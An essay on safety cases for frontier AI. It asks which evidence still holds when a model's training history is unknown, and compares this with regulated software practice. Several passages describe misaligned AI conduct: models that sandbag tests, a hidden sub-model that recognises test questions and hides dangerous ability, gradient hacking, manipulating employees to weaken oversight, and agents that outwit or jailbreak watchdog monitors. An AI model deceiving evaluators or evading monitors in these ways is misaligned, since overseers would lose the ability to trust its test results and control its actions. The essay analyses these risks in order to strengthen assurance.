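# Safety case evidence that does not depend on knowing how a model was built

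## Safety cases and how frontier models are built

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that using a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is acceptably safe. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and several other industries write them before major decisions, such as whether to build a plant or put a vehicle into service. A reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in the case, and a board or a regulator then decides. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to the reaction to industrial accidents of the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly assured safety by complying with design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

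Some researchers, governments and developers now want safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance because sound ones are very hard to write and hard to review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do.

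### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for the argument. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument may fail.

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and must support the claim that it gives amateurs no meaningful help in growing a dangerous virus. The argument is that an amateur's experiments will go wrong, that the amateur cannot fix them without expert advice, and that the chatbot cannot supply that advice. The evidence is a test in which the chatbot solved hardly any of the two hundred laboratory problems that virologists gave it. One defeater is that the virologists worded the problems poorly and better prompts would have produced the right answers. Another is that the chatbot underperformed on purpose. A third, which concerns the argument rather than the test result, is that some route to the virus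 may need no expert advice. The company has to answer each defeater or admit to less confidence in its claim.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists flaws of this kind in its report on third-party assessment. Companies treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, pick favourable results, argue in circles from unvalidated assumptions, or underrate what an attacker could do with simple techniques.

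Two features of a safety case matter when facts about a model are missing. First, the developer bears the burden of proof. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so a gap in knowledge counts against release. Second, the conclusion must be about outcomes. According to Buhl and colleagues, the case must show that the risk itself is acceptable, not just that the company followed a standard or ran state-of-the-art tests. The argument for that conclusion can still use facts about the company's conduct, for instance that it kept virology papers out of the training data.

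There is no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. In their illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand or more people reaches one in ten million. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% over a deployment period as an example threshold for the probability of a catastrophe, which might mean thousands of deaths. If the period is a year, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand. Both are illustrations, but evidence that would satisfy one could fall far short of the other.

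### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer might use into four types, and later writers have largely kept their names.

An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To support this argument, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) usually devises stand-in tasks that anyone able to cause the catastrophe could do. The team then shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them.

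In a control argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring or a blocked internet connection. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model intend harm and will pursue the best strategy open to them.

A trustworthiness argument is the claim that the system could do great harm but would not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances.

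A deference argument is based on the judgment of AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, that the system is safe. It first requires a trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in the order given here as models grow more powerful, because claims of inability become harder to support. A full case can mix types, since it covers what they call a macrosystem (all the copies of the model, together with the software and staff around them), and different parts may need different arguments.

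### How a developer makes a frontier model

Building a frontier model starts with pre-training. The developer collects a very large body of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, describes most of a model's abilities as by-products of this training. OpenAI tracks progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it has not trained on. The logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from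 about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

The numbers look unremarkable, and the chief scientist stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. So even a developer with a complete record of pre-training would not know from that record what the model can do.

The next phase is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples and turns it from a predictor of text into something like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a reward environment, a programmed setting with a rule for scoring attempts. A typical example is a coding exercise scored by automated tests. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including any trick that passes the tests without doing the task. In a common variant, the score reflects human preferences between answers. According to the OpenAI essay, the boundaries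 between these phases can blur.

The safeguards come last, and most of them are outside the model. They include classifiers that screen prompts and answers, monitors that flag suspicious accounts, and limits on who may use what. Buhl and colleagues count these as part of development too.

Each step can leave records.

| Step | Records a developer may hold |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Make-up of the dataset by category and language; share of synthetic text; rules for filtering and removing duplicates; saved versions of the model from different points in training |
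| Fine-tuning | The example sets; the domains they cover; the document that sets out intended behaviour; details of the contractors who supplied data |
| Reinforcement learning | Code of the environments and scoring rules; logs of attempts and scores |
| Safeguards | Classifier thresholds and error rates; known weaknesses; incident lists; transcripts of red-team attacks |

Many of these entries come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which lists what a company could disclose to outside evaluators. The list has no entry for reward environments, which is surprising because the scoring rule shapes behaviour so directly. If the training data includes synthetic text from an earlier model, a full history of the new model also has to include some of the earlier model's history.

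### Who may not know the history

Charnock and colleagues report that outside assessors can often do little more than query a model, that the information they receive is limited and often impossible to verify, and that they have days rather than weeks to work. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Some of these limits are policy. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and weights. Companies have a reason to withhold information, since competitors could copy leaked training methods and attackers could exploit a leaked list of weaknesses.

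A few assessors see much more evidence than the public does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and extensive other non-public data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),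 he defended the redactions, saying the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

The developer's own staff may also not know how the model was built, because they increasingly hand the work to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the building of a frontier model into research and engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude was by then writing 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code had become the bottleneck.

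Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the job from start to finish. Claude reached that level for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. For more than 90% of the work, Claude was at or above the level where it does large portions under close human direction.

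Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic's caveat that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so it measures who did the work and is weak evidence of how well any employee understands the result.

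The monitoring figures are better evidence on that point. In August, about 30,000 agents, which are copies of the model that carry out tasks with tools, were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Another system reviews the transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 to people. Business Today puts the flagging rate at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one to two million this way. Staff also see the work in other ways, mainly through code review.

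Newer evidence supports this, with a qualification. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's eleven-week assessment in November 2026 found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It also found that human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI's chief scientist attributes the faster progress of that company's pre-training in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and less to automation. AI has still made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models.

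### Black-box and white-box access

Not knowing how a model was built is different from not knowing what is inside it. Black-box evidence comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its responses, sometimes with its written reasoning. White-box evidence uses the model's weights or activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. An evaluator with white-box access can inspect and alter the activations, and can retrain the model to see what changes. Charnock and colleagues also describe grey-box access, which falls between the two and might let an evaluator see the probabilities behind each output token or fine-tune the model on custom data.

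Neither black-box nor white-box access to a model includes its training history. Someone who downloads a model with public weights has complete white-box access but often knows very little about the training data. Conversely, an auditor can read a company's training documents without having access to the model. Charnock and colleagues analyse model access and model information separately, then combine them in three proposed levels of access for evaluators. The lowest pairs black-box access with minimal information, and the highest pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. This is a sensible way to run an evaluation programme, since an evaluator whom a company trusts with one can probably be trusted with the other, but it does not settle what each contributes to a safety case.

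Some evidence supports a claim equally well however the model was built, while other evidence is no longer convincing if the model's history is unknown. How much of a safety case could still stand if a reviewer had the finished model, any test results and any amount of access to its internals, but no reliable account of who or what built it and how?

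## What it means for evidence not to depend on a model's history

Suppose two disks hold identical copies of a model, one with complete records of the training data, reward environments and code reviews, and the other with no records. Both copies would respond in the same way to the same inputs, so they are equally dangerous, but a reviewer could write a better safety case for the documented copy. Once the weights are fixed, the history affects only what people can work out about the model.

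### A test and three grades

The two disks suggest a test for any piece of evidence in a safety case. The evidence is process-independent if it would support the claim just as strongly when the development history is unknown as when it is known, given the same finished system and the same test results.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the virus example, the claim is that the chatbot cannot help an amateur, and the evidence is that it failed the laboratory test. To take invented numbers, a model without the ability fails 99% of the time, and a model that has the ability and tries its best fails 5% of the time. The ratio is about 20, which is good evidence for the claim.

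Without the history, we can't rule out that the model is capable but underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If one in ten of the capable models that could be on the disk would sandbag and always fail, capable models as a group fail 14.5% of the time, and the ratio for the same test result drops to about 7. If half of them would, the ratio drops to about 2, and the result is hardly useful.

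Nobody has good figures for how likely such histories are, so the calculation gives the direction of the effect but not a reliable estimate of its size. The answer also depends on which histories the reviewer thinks possible. A reviewer who assumes that an ordinary company used ordinary methods is already relying on a claim about the model's history. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, it seems right to take the stricter reading and allow for any history that could have produced this system and these results, including one in which AI systems with aims of their own did much of the work.

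Applied this way, the test gives three grades.

Evidence is independent of a model's history if it supports a claim equally well whatever that history is. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to print working instructions for a weapon has shown that the safeguards can fail, and no fact about how the chatbot was trained could weaken that evidence.

Evidence is conditional if it works without the model's history only when some further assumption holds, and people normally defend that assumption with process knowledge. For example, the failed laboratory test supports the claim of inability if the model was trying. A developer will usually defend that assumption by saying that nothing in the training rewarded failure. This is a process premise, a statement about the development process that the argument needs. If someone finds another way to defend the assumption, the argument no longer needs the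 premise.

Evidence is dependent if it consists of facts about a model's history, such as the company having kept virology papers out of the training data. Dependent evidence can still be strong, and a well-kept record of what went into a model may be stronger evidence than a sloppy test of its outputs.

The grade depends on both the evidence and the claim it is used to support. The failed laboratory test is independent evidence that this model gave these answers to these questions. It is conditional evidence that the model lacks the ability. It is dependent evidence that the data filter caused the failure, since the result can support that claim only for someone who knows that the company ran a filter.

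### Access, behaviour, auditors and timing

Black-box evidence can depend on a model's history. A laboratory test, for example, loses most of its force when that history is missing, whereas white-box evidence can be useful without any training records. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, and academics at MIT, Harvard and elsewhere argue that an auditor who understands the mechanism behind an answer can give stronger assurance than one who has seen only the answer. Apollo summarises their joint paper in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

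Behavioural evidence, meaning evidence about what a model does, can also depend on the model's history. For example, a company may log every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning, and the log may show that the model never tampered with the automated tests that scored it. A reviewer can use this evidence only after establishing that the log is complete and belongs to this model. Some evidence that doesn't depend on the history isn't about behaviour at all. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the only connection out of the building carries a gigabyte a day, copying the weights out takes about a thousand days. Compression would shorten that time, but the estimate doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

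Evidence from an outsider can still depend on a model's history, because an outside auditor may read the training logs. In July 2026 Apollo Research called for third-party assessments of training runs to become a standard part of frontier AI safety. Such assessments would be useful because they would make a model's history better known and more credible, but conclusions drawn from them would still depend on that history. A company's own red team can produce evidence that does not depend on the model's history if it publishes an attack that anyone can repeat.

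Whether evidence depends on a model's history also has little to do with when someone gathered it. If a reviewer interviews the engineers a month after release, every answer is still about the development process.

### Benchmarks, fine-tuning and computing power

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, which makes a high score weaker evidence of ability. Because leaked answers can only raise a score, a model that scores 5% on a test whose answers it may have seen is, if anything, weaker than one that scores 5% on a secret test. Inability arguments use low scores, so leaked answers barely weaken them, and sandbagging is the greater worry.

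Leaked test questions matter when a safety case needs a high score, such as one showing that a model refuses harmful requests, that a monitor catches attacks, or that an AI adviser is competent. The score is then conditional evidence, and the usual defence is a process premise, that the company searched the training data for the questions and removed them. Memorised good behaviour is a current concern. Charnock and colleagues think a developer's full test reports could help outsiders tell real alignment from memorisation or awareness of being tested, a concern raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

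A reviewer can also avoid having to assume that the test questions were absent from the training data, by writing them only after receiving and storing the weights. The training data then cannot contain those questions, whoever assembled it. The new questions may still resemble old ones, so this works better for a reviewer who has original ideas.

A fine-tuning test checks whether a model could do something dangerous after a little more training. Evaluators copy the finished model, collect solved examples of the dangerous task, train the copy on some of them and test it on the rest. If the copy still fails, sandbagging is a less plausible explanation, because the training directly strengthens whatever produces correct answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's abilities. The argument then doesn't need a premise about what the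 original training rewarded.

If a model still fails a test after fine-tuning, concluding that it lacks the ability means assuming that a short bout of training would have brought the ability out. Developers would defend this assumption by saying that models trained in the normal way do not resist further training, but that relies on knowing how the model was built. The result is therefore still conditional evidence, though it depends on a much milder assumption than a failed test without fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned copy succeeds on questions it has never seen, no assumption is needed, because anyone with the weights and the training examples can make the model dangerous.

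Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the clearest example of evidence that depends on a model's history. Suppose a developer argues that its model must be harmless because training it took a hundredth of the compute used for an older model with a good safety record. That amount is a historical fact that can't be determined from the finished weights, since a week's training and a year's could produce files of the same size. Inferring the model's abilities from the amount requires knowing still more history, because a model trained on text written by a much stronger model could gain considerable abilities with little compute. If an investigator checked the developer's figure against chip purchases or electricity bills, the evidence would no longer depend on the developer's word, but it would still be about the model's history.

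A model's history can also suggest where to look. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to know what share of the training data has both peaceful and harmful uses, so that they can guess what the model has learned and aim their tests accordingly. An attack found this way is still evidence that doesn't depend on the history, because it works whether or not anyone remembers how the evaluators thought of it. But the claim that they looked in all the right places does depend on the history.

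### The look-up table and the hidden sub-model

Two imaginary, unrealistic systems show how much evaluators assume when they run an ordinary test. An evaluator sends each system a fixed set of questions about biological weapons and records the answers.

One system is a look-up table that contains only the answers the evaluator recorded for the questions in the test set. The evaluator concludes that the system has a dangerous ability, but it is useless to anyone with a question outside the set. This mistake errs on the side of caution. A table of polite refusals would pass a test of good conduct in the same way, and wrongly concluding that it is well behaved could do harm.

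The other system is a capable model with a sub-model inside it. It checks whether each incoming question belongs to the test set. If so, the sub-model answers and shows no sign of the ability. Otherwise, the rest of the system answers with full ability. The evaluator concludes that the system cannot help build a weapon, but the system then helps the next person who asks. If the sub-model is an exact copy of a well-behaved model, the system also passes every test of character.

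For any finite set of questions and recorded answers, someone could construct two systems that give those answers but differ on other questions. Test results therefore imply nothing about a question that nobody asked, unless an assumption links them to it. The evidence that machine-learning models generalise well to new data has the same limit, because it consists of further tests. If a model trained on one dataset does well on another, its performance on a third is still unknown.

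If a system correctly answers new questions that a reviewer wrote after receiving it, the reviewer can rule out a look-up table without knowing the system's history. New questions also expose a hidden sub-model if the system recognises tests by comparing questions with a stored list. This doesn't work if the system recognises tests by their general style. Researchers have proved theorems about that problem.

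Hardly anyone believes that a commercial chatbot contains such a switch, and some of that confidence plainly comes from process knowledge. Nobody at the company set out to build one, and training a model to predict the next token gives no obvious reason for one to appear. Reinforcement learning is less reassuring because it strengthens whatever scores well. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used for production models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. The group had already found, in March 2025, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation, which is half of what the imaginary system does.

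The rest of the confidence comes from experience with earlier models. Millions of people have used them, and if those models had been hiding a great deal, somebody would probably have noticed. To apply this evidence to a new model, a reviewer has to assume that the new model is similar, usually because its developers built it in much the same way. Anyone with the weights can see the architecture, but models with the same architecture can behave very differently depending on their training. On balance, most of the confidence rests on knowledge of how the model was built, so it should weaken as AI systems do more of the building and people understand less of it.

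### Process and product in software engineering

Engineers met a version of this problem decades ago with ordinary software. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explain in *Software safety* that hardware wears out at measurable rates, while software fails because of design mistakes. Testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate of between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand per hour, but the most critical aircraft software needs a rate of one in a billion per hour. A 1991 paper estimated that demonstrating this rate by testing would take 114,155 years.

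The aviation standard DO-178B and the general safety standard IEC 61508 regulate how software is developed. They sort software into levels by how much harm it could do and prescribe more rigorous development for the higher levels. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that risk falls as the level rises, although he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. He also set out the advantages of using evidence about the product instead of the process.

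Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate, but they think rigorous development gives people a reason to trust what it produces, such as test results and mathematical proofs. In the same way, knowing how an AI model was built gives people a reason to trust conditional evidence about it.

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly proposed a framework for software evidence that is "largely independent of the development process", but it still needs some evidence about how the work was done. Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. For example, an analysis of its longest possible running time can show that it will never respond too late. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example that the analysts were competent and analysed the version the customer received. Weaver and colleagues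 expect most goals to need both.

For an AI model, part of that backing is available without knowing its history. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change during a 20-day evaluation, leaving the tested version too different from the released one. A reviewer can settle this by comparing the two sets of weights. The testers' competence is harder to establish, but it concerns the testing, not how the model was built.

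### Software of uncertain pedigree

Sometimes a piece of software has no development records, or its supplier will not share them. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, commissioned two 2001 reports from the consultancy Adelard on how engineers could use such software in safety-related equipment. Adelard called it software of uncertain pedigree, or SOUP. The medical-device standard IEC 62304 has a similar category, which includes older software without adequate development records, according to LIMSWiki's *Software of unknown pedigree*.

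In their research summary *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome recommend an "evidence profile" for each component, which lists its tests, any analysis, its record in use and any outside certification. They think black-box evidence will often be enough, but engineers may also have to analyse the source code for more critical uses.

They also give a formula for how much a record in use is worth. If a program starts with N faults, and each fault causes d failures before someone fixes it, then after a total usage time t the average time to the next failure is at least

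(e × t) / (N × d), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose a program starts with 50 faults, developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, and customers have used the program for a combined 1,000 years. The average time to failure is then at least 54 years. If an upgrade adds 10 new faults and customers have used the new version for a combined 10 years, the guaranteed minimum falls below 3 years, so a product that keeps changing never builds up a good record.

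Nobody can count N directly. Bishop and colleagues say N is lower for small programs and for programs with a good development process, so a formula meant for software of unknown origin still relies on an assumption about how the software was developed. The formula would be even harder to apply to a language model, because a model has no list of separate faults that engineers can fix one by one, and its successor may be released within months.

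The other half of their advice is to limit the damage. Engineers can isolate the component, restrict which of its features the rest of the system can reach, check that its results are plausible, or install an interlock outside it. These measures work for much the same reason as the control arguments in a frontier safety case, since an interlock stops a bad output whatever caused it.

The worked example in the summary is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on handling explosive dusts. Its safety case set a limit of one dangerous result per hundred consultations. The program used Microsoft Windows, a C++ compiler and a commercial version of the programming language Prolog. Adelard knew little about how these were developed, and the main evidence for them was their large number of users and their suppliers' track records. To guard against faulty code from the Prolog system, the engineers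 relied on a separate analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests. They wrote DUST-EXPERT itself by a prescribed process and submitted documents and audits to show this. The unknown history was therefore limited to the tools, whereas for a frontier model with no reliable records it would include the part that gives the advice.

### The nuclear regulator's two legs

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for both kinds of evidence when software protects a reactor. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to look for "production excellence", meaning good practice at every stage from the specification to the working system, and for independent confidence-building, meaning a thorough examination of the finished product by a team with no ties to the supplier. ONR may expect less of one leg of the evidence if the other is especially strong, but "both legs need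 to be sound".

ONR uses "independent" to mean independent of the supplier, which is different from process-independent. It wants the outside team to check the design and production processes as well as the product, so the history remains part of the case. The guide's examples of confidence-building measures include evidence of the manufacturer's pedigree.

The two legs also affect each other. If the outside team finds many faults in the product, the operator has to correct them, go back through the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the outside checks. Faults in the product are evidence about its history, and they tend to lower confidence even in parts of the software where nobody found any.

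Statistical testing, which belongs mostly to the confidence-building leg, shows what testing only the product can achieve. If software fails on one demand in 10,000, the chance that it passes n random tests without a failure is 0.9999 to the power n, which falls to 1% at about 46,000 tests. ONR therefore requires roughly that many failure-free tests for a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence. ONR considers this the strongest claim that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. A claim a thousand times stronger would take about 46 million tests without a failure.

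The calculation assumes that the testers draw their tests at random from the demands the system will meet in service, and that the system responds to a test as it would to a real demand. Nobody doubts the second assumption for reactor software, which does not try to pass tests. But it is in dispute for a model that may recognise tests, and running more tests does not support it.

ONR makes some allowance for missing records, because operators buy instruments with built-in software from manufacturers who regard their methods as trade secrets. Fletcher and Guerra (2019) describe the same difficulty with off-the-shelf industrial controllers whose suppliers won't provide information. For the lowest of its three safety classes, ONR may accept a device whose source code the operator cannot obtain, if the operator compensates with a broad range of other measures, such as extra testing. In the middle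 class, an operator who has made every reasonable attempt to get the code may be able to use statistical testing. In all three classes, however, ONR's example scheme requires evidence of how the manufacturer developed the device.

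## Which evidence in the published safety case sketches needs the history

Most published safety cases for frontier AI are sketches. Anthropic's 2024 sketches for ASL-4, a high safety level in the company's scaling policy, outline an argument but leave out the measurements and experiments that could make a full case hundreds of pages long. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) thought that nobody could yet write a case covering every risk over a system's whole life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialise in safety assurance, criticise the foundations of this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

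Even a sketch shows where an argument relies on a premise about how the model was built. The sketches state some of these premises, but a reviewer notices others only when there are no records to look at.

### Showing that a model cannot do harm

Clymer and colleagues start a safety case with the claim that a macrosystem is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during its deployment window, the period for which reviewers approve it. The developer then describes the macrosystem, which may include "sensitive details such as how models were trained". Next, the developer divides the broad claim into narrower ones, such as that no model will copy its own weights off the company's servers, and argues for each.

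The main evidence for inability is failure on stand-in tasks. One danger is a model that earns money on the internet, copies itself and slowly gathers power. A possible stand-in is using a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A reviewer can judge whether that task is a good stand-in without any training records, because the answer depends on facts about the internet.

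The developer also has to show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. Clymer and colleagues list four ways this could go wrong:

- The model can do the task, but by a different route from the one in the training examples.
- The optimisation fails.
- The examples are too few or too similar.
- An advanced model resists the training, which researchers call gradient hacking.

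Evaluators can reduce the first three risks by collecting more varied examples and running the training several times. Extra effort does much less to reduce the risk of resistance, so the developer still needs the process premise that the original training did not produce a model that resists. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand the assumptions behind fine-tuning tests well.

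The safety case must also show that the model stays incapable after release. Clymer and colleagues suggest repeating the tests during deployment, or forecasting the model's abilities from the relationship between training compute and capability. Repeated tests need the same premise as the first test. The forecast depends on knowing how the model was built, as does any inference from training compute.

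Finally, the red team has to be roughly as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. It will probably miss some, and someone may later invent better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, measured by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, fell so far short of dangerous ability that better scaffolding would hardly matter. The margin covers mistakes by the red team, but the argument still needs the premise about the model's training, because a model that fails the hard task on purpose can also fail the easier ones on purpose.

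### The cyber template and the scaling trend

Goemans and colleagues apply the inability argument to hacking. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in a given deployment. They set no numerical threshold because they think nobody can reliably measure a frontier model's risk against one.

Two kinds of step connect the top claim to the evidence. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, a developer replaces "the model is bad at finding security holes" with "the model failed this set of tasks", and adds a side-claim that the tasks resemble real attacks. Premises about the training process tend to enter through substitution, because developers often treat two models as similar on the grounds that the same people trained them in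 the same way.

For familiar kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest ways the model could help an attacker. A typical concern is that the model could raise a technical non-expert looking for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators give the model capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They can run the tests automatically, add human oversight, or compare how well people do with and without the model. Experts then judge whether the tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks, and the developer shows that the evaluators followed good testing practice. This evidence is about the tasks and the testers, so missing training records do not affect it.

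The template also has a branch on sandbagging, where the main evidence is fine-tuning. That evidence relies on the model family's scaling trend, which relates test scores to model size or training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three earlier models scored 10%, 20% and 30%, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. The next model, trained with another tenfold increase, should score about 40%. If it scores 38% after fine-tuning, the evaluators have probably brought out most of its ability. A score of 15% would suggest that it is holding back or that the fine-tuning failed.

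This comparison is useful, but it depends on at least three facts about the past. The developer's compute figures must be right. The new model must belong to the same family as the earlier ones, because a change in the data or a large increase in reinforcement learning could move it off the earlier trend. And the earlier models must have scored as well as they could, or their low scores would have pulled the trend down. A reviewer who has the new weights but knows nothing about the family has nothing to compare the 38% with.

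For unfamiliar attacks, there is no list of tasks to test the model on, so the evidence is that the developer watches for new kinds of attack after release, has a written procedure for revising the safety case, and will respond effectively. A reviewer can check these arrangements without knowing how anyone trained the model. Goemans and colleagues point out that they work badly for a model with public weights, because the developer can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

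Goemans and colleagues also name development logs as a possible kind of evidence, and these are dependent by definition.

### Scheming and manipulation

Scheming means that an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set out three main arguments against harm from scheming: the model cannot scheme, it could scheme but could not do harm that way, or control measures would stop it. They add evidence that the model is reasonably aligned with its developers as further support. They acknowledge that developers cannot yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

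Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the first argument into tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They measured two abilities that they think a successful schemer needs. Five evaluations tested whether a model could reason its way around oversight, and eleven tested whether it could reason about itself and its situation. Their main claim is that a model that fails these evaluations is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. They found no concerning level of either ability in the frontier models of the time.

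The weak point is again the inference from a model failing a test to its being unable to pass. That inference is safe for a model far too weak to scheme, because failing convincingly on purpose also takes some understanding of the model's situation. The tests therefore have some support that does not come from the training records. But for a model near the threshold for scheming, the developer must again argue that the model had no reason to fail on purpose, and a deceptive model would have a reason to score low on a test of the ability to deceive.

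*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers a model working inside an AI company that manipulates employees to weaken human oversight. Its framework uses inability, control and trustworthiness arguments to support the top claim that this will not lead to catastrophe. The inability argument needs the usual premise that the model was trying when tested. The trustworthiness argument needs some reason to think that good conduct in tests will continue at work, and in practice the developer would probably look to the model's training for that reason.

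### Watchdogs and planted triggers

Trustworthiness arguments must also address failures too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Clymer and colleagues do not think this formula gives a realistic estimate, partly because a company that caught a failed attempt would tighten its defences. But it shows why a clean test record for one copy is not enough.

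The proposed answer is fault tolerance, as in a car with separate brakes for each wheel. The developer arranges the system so that several models would have to misbehave at once to cause harm. For example, two watchdog models might check everything an agent does. If each of the three goes wrong once in a thousand actions, independently of the others, all three go wrong together once in a billion actions. The developer counts the individual failures and releases the system to more users in stages, so that it can see a rising failure rate before failures begin to coincide.

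Counting failures doesn't require the training history, but showing that they are independent may well require it, and most of the safety comes from that independence. Clymer and colleagues therefore list possible causes of simultaneous failures: shared mistakes, an agent that outwits every watchdog, a jailbreak (a prompt that breaks a model's safety training) that disables all the watchdogs, planted triggers, and models that fake good behaviour.

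Watchdogs trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes, so Clymer and colleagues suggest training them on different data. The training record is dependent evidence that their mistakes will differ. Clymer and colleagues also note that developers can easily check this by experiment. If two watchdogs each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both should miss about one attack in ten thousand. If testers find that both miss one in two hundred, the watchdogs share a blind spot, even if the records show that their training data differed. A reviewer without the records could use this measurement instead, though only for the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

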